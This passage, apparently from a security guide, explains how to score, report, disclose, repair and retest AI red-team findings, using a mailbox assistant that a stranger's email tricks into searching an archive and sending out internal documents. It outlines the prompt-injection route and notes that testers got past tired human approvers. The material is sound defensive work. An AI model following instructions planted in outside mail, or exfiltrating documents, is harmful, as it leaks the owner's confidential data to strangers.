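The mailbox company can't tell from any of these sources how likely it is to be harmed. It does know three things that make an attack more attractive: anybody can write to the mailbox, the reply can carry a document back to the sender, and the attacker needs no account. The archive's value to a stranger also matters, and a shipping company's old delivery notes are probably less tempting than a law firm's drafts.

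A company's own mail provides limited direct evidence. Suppose the security staff examine 3,000 randomly chosen emails and find no planted instructions. By the same rule that applies to failed trials, the upper limit on the rate of hostile emails is about three in 3,000, or 0.1%. If the mailbox receives 50 emails a day, up to about 18 a year could still be hostile. The staff could also have missed some, since attackers try to make planted text hard to notice.

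The report should therefore give likelihood separately from severity, as a judgement with reasons, such as "Likely, because anyone can send the email and the assistant replies automatically." The owner can then question those reasons when new evidence appears, which is much harder to do with a single score that combines likelihood and severity.

The owner may not need a precise figure if the fix is easy. Wilson's recommendations, as Constantin summarises them, include read-only tools, requests that run under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. For the mailbox, the company could stop the assistant from searching the archive while it handles outside mail. If that takes a day's work and causes little inconvenience, it is worth doing even if the chance of a £500,000 leak is only 1% a year,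 because the expected loss is £5,000 a year.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, warns against answering every such risk with another gate or approval step. He told ReversingLabs that an agent behaves differently on each run, so nobody can approve everything it does in advance, and that companies should concentrate on detecting failures quickly and learning from them. Blocking the archive search is still the safer first step, because by the time anyone detects a leaked document, the stranger already has it. With the block in place, the company could keep recording each time an outside email leads the assistant to attempt a search, which would provide the missing evidence of how many strangers are trying.

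## Writing the report, fixing and retesting

The mailbox company can't decide to block the archive search until the testers explain that the search was part of the leak. A report that listed only "prompt injection, 6.5" would leave this out. The report also has readers with different needs. An executive decides whether to pay for a fix, an engineer makes the change, and a tester may return months later to check that it worked.

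### What a finding should contain

The executive needs to know the consequence for the business, such as "a stranger can obtain internal documents by emailing the shared mailbox." Writing that "the assistant is susceptible to indirect prompt injection" is less useful because this is true of nearly every assistant that reads outside text. The engineer needs to know where the attacker starts and each step of the attack, because changing any one step might stop it.

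Whoever retests a fix needs to know exactly what the first team tested. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. AI developers told them that a model's name isn't enough to fix a flaw, because people reach the same model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers also need the version, the means of access and the user's location, which can determine the relevant law. Most of the 12 systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text. For a company's own assistant, the report should also include the system prompt, tools, permissions and filters.

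A finding should state how many trials were run, how many succeeded, and what counted as success. The supporting evidence can go in a separate file. AISI Japan advises testers to keep the logs from automated tools, to record manual attacks by routing them through a proxy (a program that copies everything passing through it), and to take a screenshot of each success. Few people should have access to this file, because it will contain a working attack and perhaps some leaked documents. The finding can describe what the hostile email achieved without reproducing it.

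If a model produces child sexual abuse material, taking a screenshot is the wrong response, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. A company whose assistant can generate images should get legal advice on this risk before testing starts.

### The mailbox finding

The testers could write up the mailbox case like this, with some invented details:

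| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Consequence | A stranger can obtain internal documents by emailing the shared mailbox. |
| Starting position | Any outside email address, with no account or password |
| Route | An employee asks for a summary. The assistant reads the stranger's email, searches the archive and sends the stranger a document. Nobody approves the message. |
| Configuration | Production tools, permissions and filters; exact versions of the model, system prompt and mail software in the evidence file |
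| Result | A marked test document reached the outside address in 6 of 40 trials (15%; 95% interval 7% to 29%). All trials used the same email. |
| Evidence | Mail logs, tool calls and the six messages received, in a restricted folder |
| Severity | 8.3 (High) if the archive holds documents whose release would seriously harm the company; 4.7 (Medium) if it holds little of that kind |
| Method and reasons | CVSS 3.1 with environmental metrics. Network attack, low complexity, no privileges, scope unchanged, high loss of confidentiality, no other loss. User interaction is "required" because an employee has to ask for a summary. |
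| Likelihood | Likely, because anyone can write to the mailbox and staff ask for summaries every day |
| Repair | Today: switch off the sending tool. Permanently: block archive searches while the assistant handles outside mail. |
| Owner | The manager of the mailbox service, with a progress report due in two weeks |
| Not tested | Emails revised after a failure, attachments, other languages, and whether security staff would notice a leak |

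The executive can stop after the first row, and the engineer can start work without asking the testers what they meant.

### A severity range and the assumption behind it

The base score for this finding is 6.5, which is Medium. A company that saw only that number might put the leak in the middle of its repair list. The range shows that the score depends on how much harm the company would suffer if an outsider read the archive. The score is 8.3 if the need for confidentiality is high, 4.7 if it is low, and 6.5 if it is in between. Someone who knows the business can probably work out in an afternoon which score applies.

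Another thousand trials wouldn't narrow this range, because it isn't a confidence interval. It also doesn't include every score that a competent assessor could defend. For the mailbox, those scores run from 3.1 to 9.3, which is too wide to be useful. The testers should settle the smaller disputes themselves, give a reason for each choice, and leave open only the assumption that would change the decision and that the owner is better placed to judge.

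A sample final report in Japanese, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), shows how much can depend on an assumption that isn't next to the rating. The tested system answers employees' questions from internal documents. The testers ran 61 prepared attack procedures, 12 modified ones and 27 new ones. Seven succeeded or may have succeeded, and the testers grouped them into three findings: prompt injection, poor filtering of confidential documents, and possible exposure of the system prompt.

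AISI Japan rates impact and feasibility from 1 to 3 and adds the two scores. A total of 5 or 6 is High, and the company has to repair the current system. A total of 3 or 4 is Medium, and the repair can wait until the company next replaces the system. A total of 2 is Low and needs no repair in the current system. Prompt injection gets 3 for its most serious impacts and 1 for feasibility, so it is Medium.

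The feasibility rating of 1 is surprising, because the same scale gives 3 to an attack that needs no special technical knowledge, and the injection that worked was a few plain sentences. A rating of 2 would be enough to make the finding High. AISI Japan may have chosen 1 because only employees can use the system, since the scale also gives 1 to attacks that need special access. The sample mentions elsewhere that employees check the answers before customers see them and that no other software acts on the output. Putting these facts beside the rating would show readers what would have to change for the finding to become urgent.

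Showing the inputs also helps readers find mistakes. One of the prompt injection risks has medium impact and low feasibility, which should total 3, but the sample gives it 4. Both totals are rated Medium, so the error doesn't change the final label, but a reader who saw only that label couldn't have found it.

### What the published formats include

AISI Japan splits reporting into two documents. The attackers write a results report, and the system's managers check it for factual errors. The manager responsible for the system then writes the final report, which adds the business impact and the risk rating. This lets everyone agree on what happened before they argue about how much it matters. But it also lets managers rate the flaws in their own systems, so the final report should keep any rating the testers gave and include the manager's reasons for any change.

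The sample states that the testers didn't check whether the system's answers were true, and that the results don't guarantee that there are no other vulnerabilities. It also marks as skipped three attack scenarios about users reaching documents they had no right to open. A client worried about confidential documents would want those tested next.

It is weaker on measurement. It records each attack as a success or a possible success without giving the number of attempts, even though AISI Japan's own guide recommends repeating attacks because models vary. A note on the system diagram explains that the testers assumed a misfiled confidential document and a poisoned document to make the attacks succeed, and adds that an actual results report needn't include this. The note may mean only that most real tests won't have such conditions. If testers plant documents, they should disclose it, or the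 client may think that staff had misplaced a confidential file.

OWASP provides a machine-readable format for AIVSS assessments. Each finding must have an identifier, a risk category, the CVSS vector, the ten agent factors and the resulting scores, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The system's version and a written description of the finding are optional. The format has no dedicated fields for the number of trials, the attacker's starting position, the evidence, the repair or its owner, and no place to explain why a factor got 1 instead of 0.5. It allows extra fields, so a company can add these.

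OWASP's format requires the inputs to the AIVSS score, but its main text makes recording them optional and treats the single score as the reported result. A client should ask for the full record, because the score alone can't show whether it resulted from the agent's powers or the underlying flaw.

After their survey, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting flaws to outsiders. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. If the report involves abuse material, the form ends there and directs the user to the appropriate authorities.

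A testing firm could reasonably follow AISI Japan in separating facts from business impact, attach the scores in OWASP's format, and use FLARE-AI if a vendor also needs to know. It would still need the one-page finding, because an executive won't read a data file and a vendor doesn't need the client's internal debate about risk.

### Who can repair what

The company that runs an assistant controls its permissions and data flows, so it doesn't need to ask anyone before stopping the mailbox assistant from searching the archive.

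A software vendor can change the product for all its customers, for example by requiring approval by default before an agent sends a file outside the company. ServiceNow changed only its documentation after Costello's report, so customers who wanted more protection had to change their own settings.

The model provider can train the model to resist planted instructions, which could help every product that uses it. But the provider doesn't know which documents a particular assistant can reach, and it can't promise complete resistance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly, at significant expense or with a loss of performance. It recommends that disclosures emphasise mitigations over patches.

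The report should assign each fix to the party that can make it. If the only recommendation is "ask the supplier to fix the model", the client may wait indefinitely while the documents remain exposed. The mailbox company built its own software, so it can change everything except the model.

### When other companies have the same flaw

If the company had bought its assistant, the vendor's other customers might have the same leak. The testers usually owe their client confidentiality, so the contract should specify who may tell the vendor and when. The vendor needs the attack route, the versions and the trial results, but not the names of the client's documents.

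*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as a process that starts when someone finds a vulnerability and ends only when nobody else needs to hear about it and no further action is necessary. The list of people to tell about an AI flaw can be long, because many products may use the same model or design.

Lauren McIlvenny, of the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a tester who has examined one product can't easily see which others share its weakness. She thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, and that people who do report one often tell only one vendor.

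That vendor may not pass the report on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn everyone has to fill in a separate form for each recipient, and the forms in the survey ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

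FLARE-AI turns one submission into a standard report and can send it to several developers, government agencies, incident databases and coordinators. One possible recipient is VINCE, CERT/CC's reporting platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists there review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, so a company can download one and have its lawyers check it before anyone else sees it.

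It is not yet known whether this speeds up repairs. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions of the form on real flaws they had already found, and used their comments to improve it, but left comparing it with existing systems for later. Whichever form a company uses, the report should state whether the flaw is already public or soon will be. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this was critical for deciding what to handle first, yet only CERT/CC and Google asked for it.

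CERT/CC can also issue CVE numbers and public vulnerability notes. Before the current AI assistants existed, its staff explored what would happen if flaws in machine learning received identifiers (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*). It is hard to decide what one identifier should cover in the case of prompt injection. A CVE for a model's general susceptibility would apply to thousands of products and might never be closed, whereas a CVE for a particular leak in one product, such as EchoLeak, describes something the vendor can stop.

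A CVE for a hosted service is useful even when customers have no patch to install, because it alerts them to check their logs for leaks that happened before the fix, and perhaps to reconsider what the product can access. Guidance from CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan and the Netherlands covers how to assign CVEs, and CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that it addresses online service providers as well as software manufacturers. The guidance only sets out best practices, so a vendor can still stay silent, as three did after Aonan Guan's reports on their coding agents.

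The mailbox company's own assistant doesn't need a CVE, since nobody else runs it. If the testers traced part of the leak to a shared component, such as an open-source agent framework, the company should tell its maintainers.

### Repairs when the model stays susceptible

For prompt injection, the AISI Japan sample suggests separating the system prompt from the user's text, putting that text in a fixed place in a template, and filtering out suspicious instructions. All three take little effort and are worth doing, but the model may still follow injected instructions despite them. The sample's remedies for the confidential documents are stronger because they include controlling who can open each document. It also suggests scanning new documents for labels such as "internal only", which won't catch a sensitive document that nobody labelled.

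The mailbox company should start by limiting what the assistant can reach. The block on archive searches has to be in the software that runs the tools, because the model might follow a stranger's email over a system prompt instruction not to search. If the software refuses the search, the assistant can't retrieve a document that way, however persuasive the email is.

Some assistants need the archive to answer outside mail. For these, the company could require an employee to approve any message that sends an archive document to an outside address, with the recipient and the document clearly visible. Microsoft's red team got past approval steps partly because reviewers were tired, but reviewing only these messages would produce far fewer requests than reviewing every reply. Approval is still a weaker fix than the block, which the company should prefer if the assistant can do its job without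 the archive.

AISI Japan has the system's manager sort repairs into emergency, interim and permanent measures, and consider prevention, detection and response separately. The best permanent repair for the mailbox may take a few days, so the company can switch off the sending tool as an emergency measure and turn it back on once the block works. Logs of refused searches then provide detection. AISI Japan also includes changes to how people work, such as making one manager responsible for approving any new tool.

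### Retesting

The retest should use the original success criterion, which in the mailbox case is a marked document reaching an outside address. If the testers counted strange summaries instead, nobody could compare the results from before and after the repair. They should resend the original email and also write new ones, because a filter might recognise only the original. They should also request ordinary summaries, because an assistant that no longer reads outside mail would pass every security trial but could not do its job.

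The number of trials the testers need depends on the repair. If the software blocks the search, they can check the rule directly, then test it with each kind of outside text the assistant handles, including emails an employee has forwarded and text saved in its memory. A few trials of each should be enough, because the outcome no longer depends on how the model responds. A single successful search would mean the block has a gap.

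If the company relies on a filter or a new model, the evidence is still statistical. Suppose the testers run 40 new trials and see no leaks. If the attack still succeeded 15% of the time, they would get this result only about 0.15% of the time, so the repair has almost certainly helped against emails like these. But the result is also compatible with a success rate of about 7%, and at that rate ten summaries are slightly more likely than not to include a leak. The testers should report "no leaks in 40 trials" and avoid the word "fixed".

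A testing firm's repair rate, the share of findings its clients have fixed, also depends on what the firm counts as fixed. Suppose that out of ten findings, retests confirm four repairs, clients report three more without a retest, clients accept the risk of two, and one is ignored. The firm could accurately advertise that retests confirmed repairs for 40% of findings, that repairs were confirmed or reported for 70%, or that clients resolved 90%. Clients who pay for a retest may also be more diligent than others, so even the confirmed rate may not apply to companies in general.

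The repair rate is more informative if the firm counts permission errors separately from cases where the model was misled, because an administrator can completely fix a permission error. One in six reports to Google's AI bounty led to a product change, but that isn't a repair rate, because some of the other reports may not have described a real flaw.

### Accepting the remaining risk

After the company blocks the search, a stranger's email can still distort a summary, and an employee might pay a false invoice as a result. OWASP lists the usual options for such a risk: reduce it, transfer it, accept it within agreed limits, or avoid it by changing the agent or removing a function. The company might require staff to check payment details against the original email, then accept the remaining risk.

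The testers can describe the remaining risk but shouldn't accept it for the company, because they won't bear the loss. A developer who is eager to launch the assistant shouldn't accept it either. Under OWASP's guidance, system owners and other business stakeholders define how much risk is acceptable. OWASP also recommends a governance board that includes the heads of security, legal and privacy, and a separate committee that classifies each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before deployment. High-risk agents need further approval before release.

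A company with one AI assistant needs a named executive who can pay for further repairs or switch the assistant off, but it hardly needs two committees. AISI Japan also involves executives, who approve the improvement plan and review its progress at their meetings.

The executive should sign a short record of the remaining consequence, the latest retest result, the reason for accepting the risk and a review date. It should also list the changes that would end the acceptance early. AISI Japan's sample warns that its risks could become real if later changes to the system undo the conditions that limit them, such as employees checking every answer. For the mailbox assistant, the acceptance should end if someone gives the assistant a payment tool, lets it search the archive again while it handles outside mail, or replaces its model.
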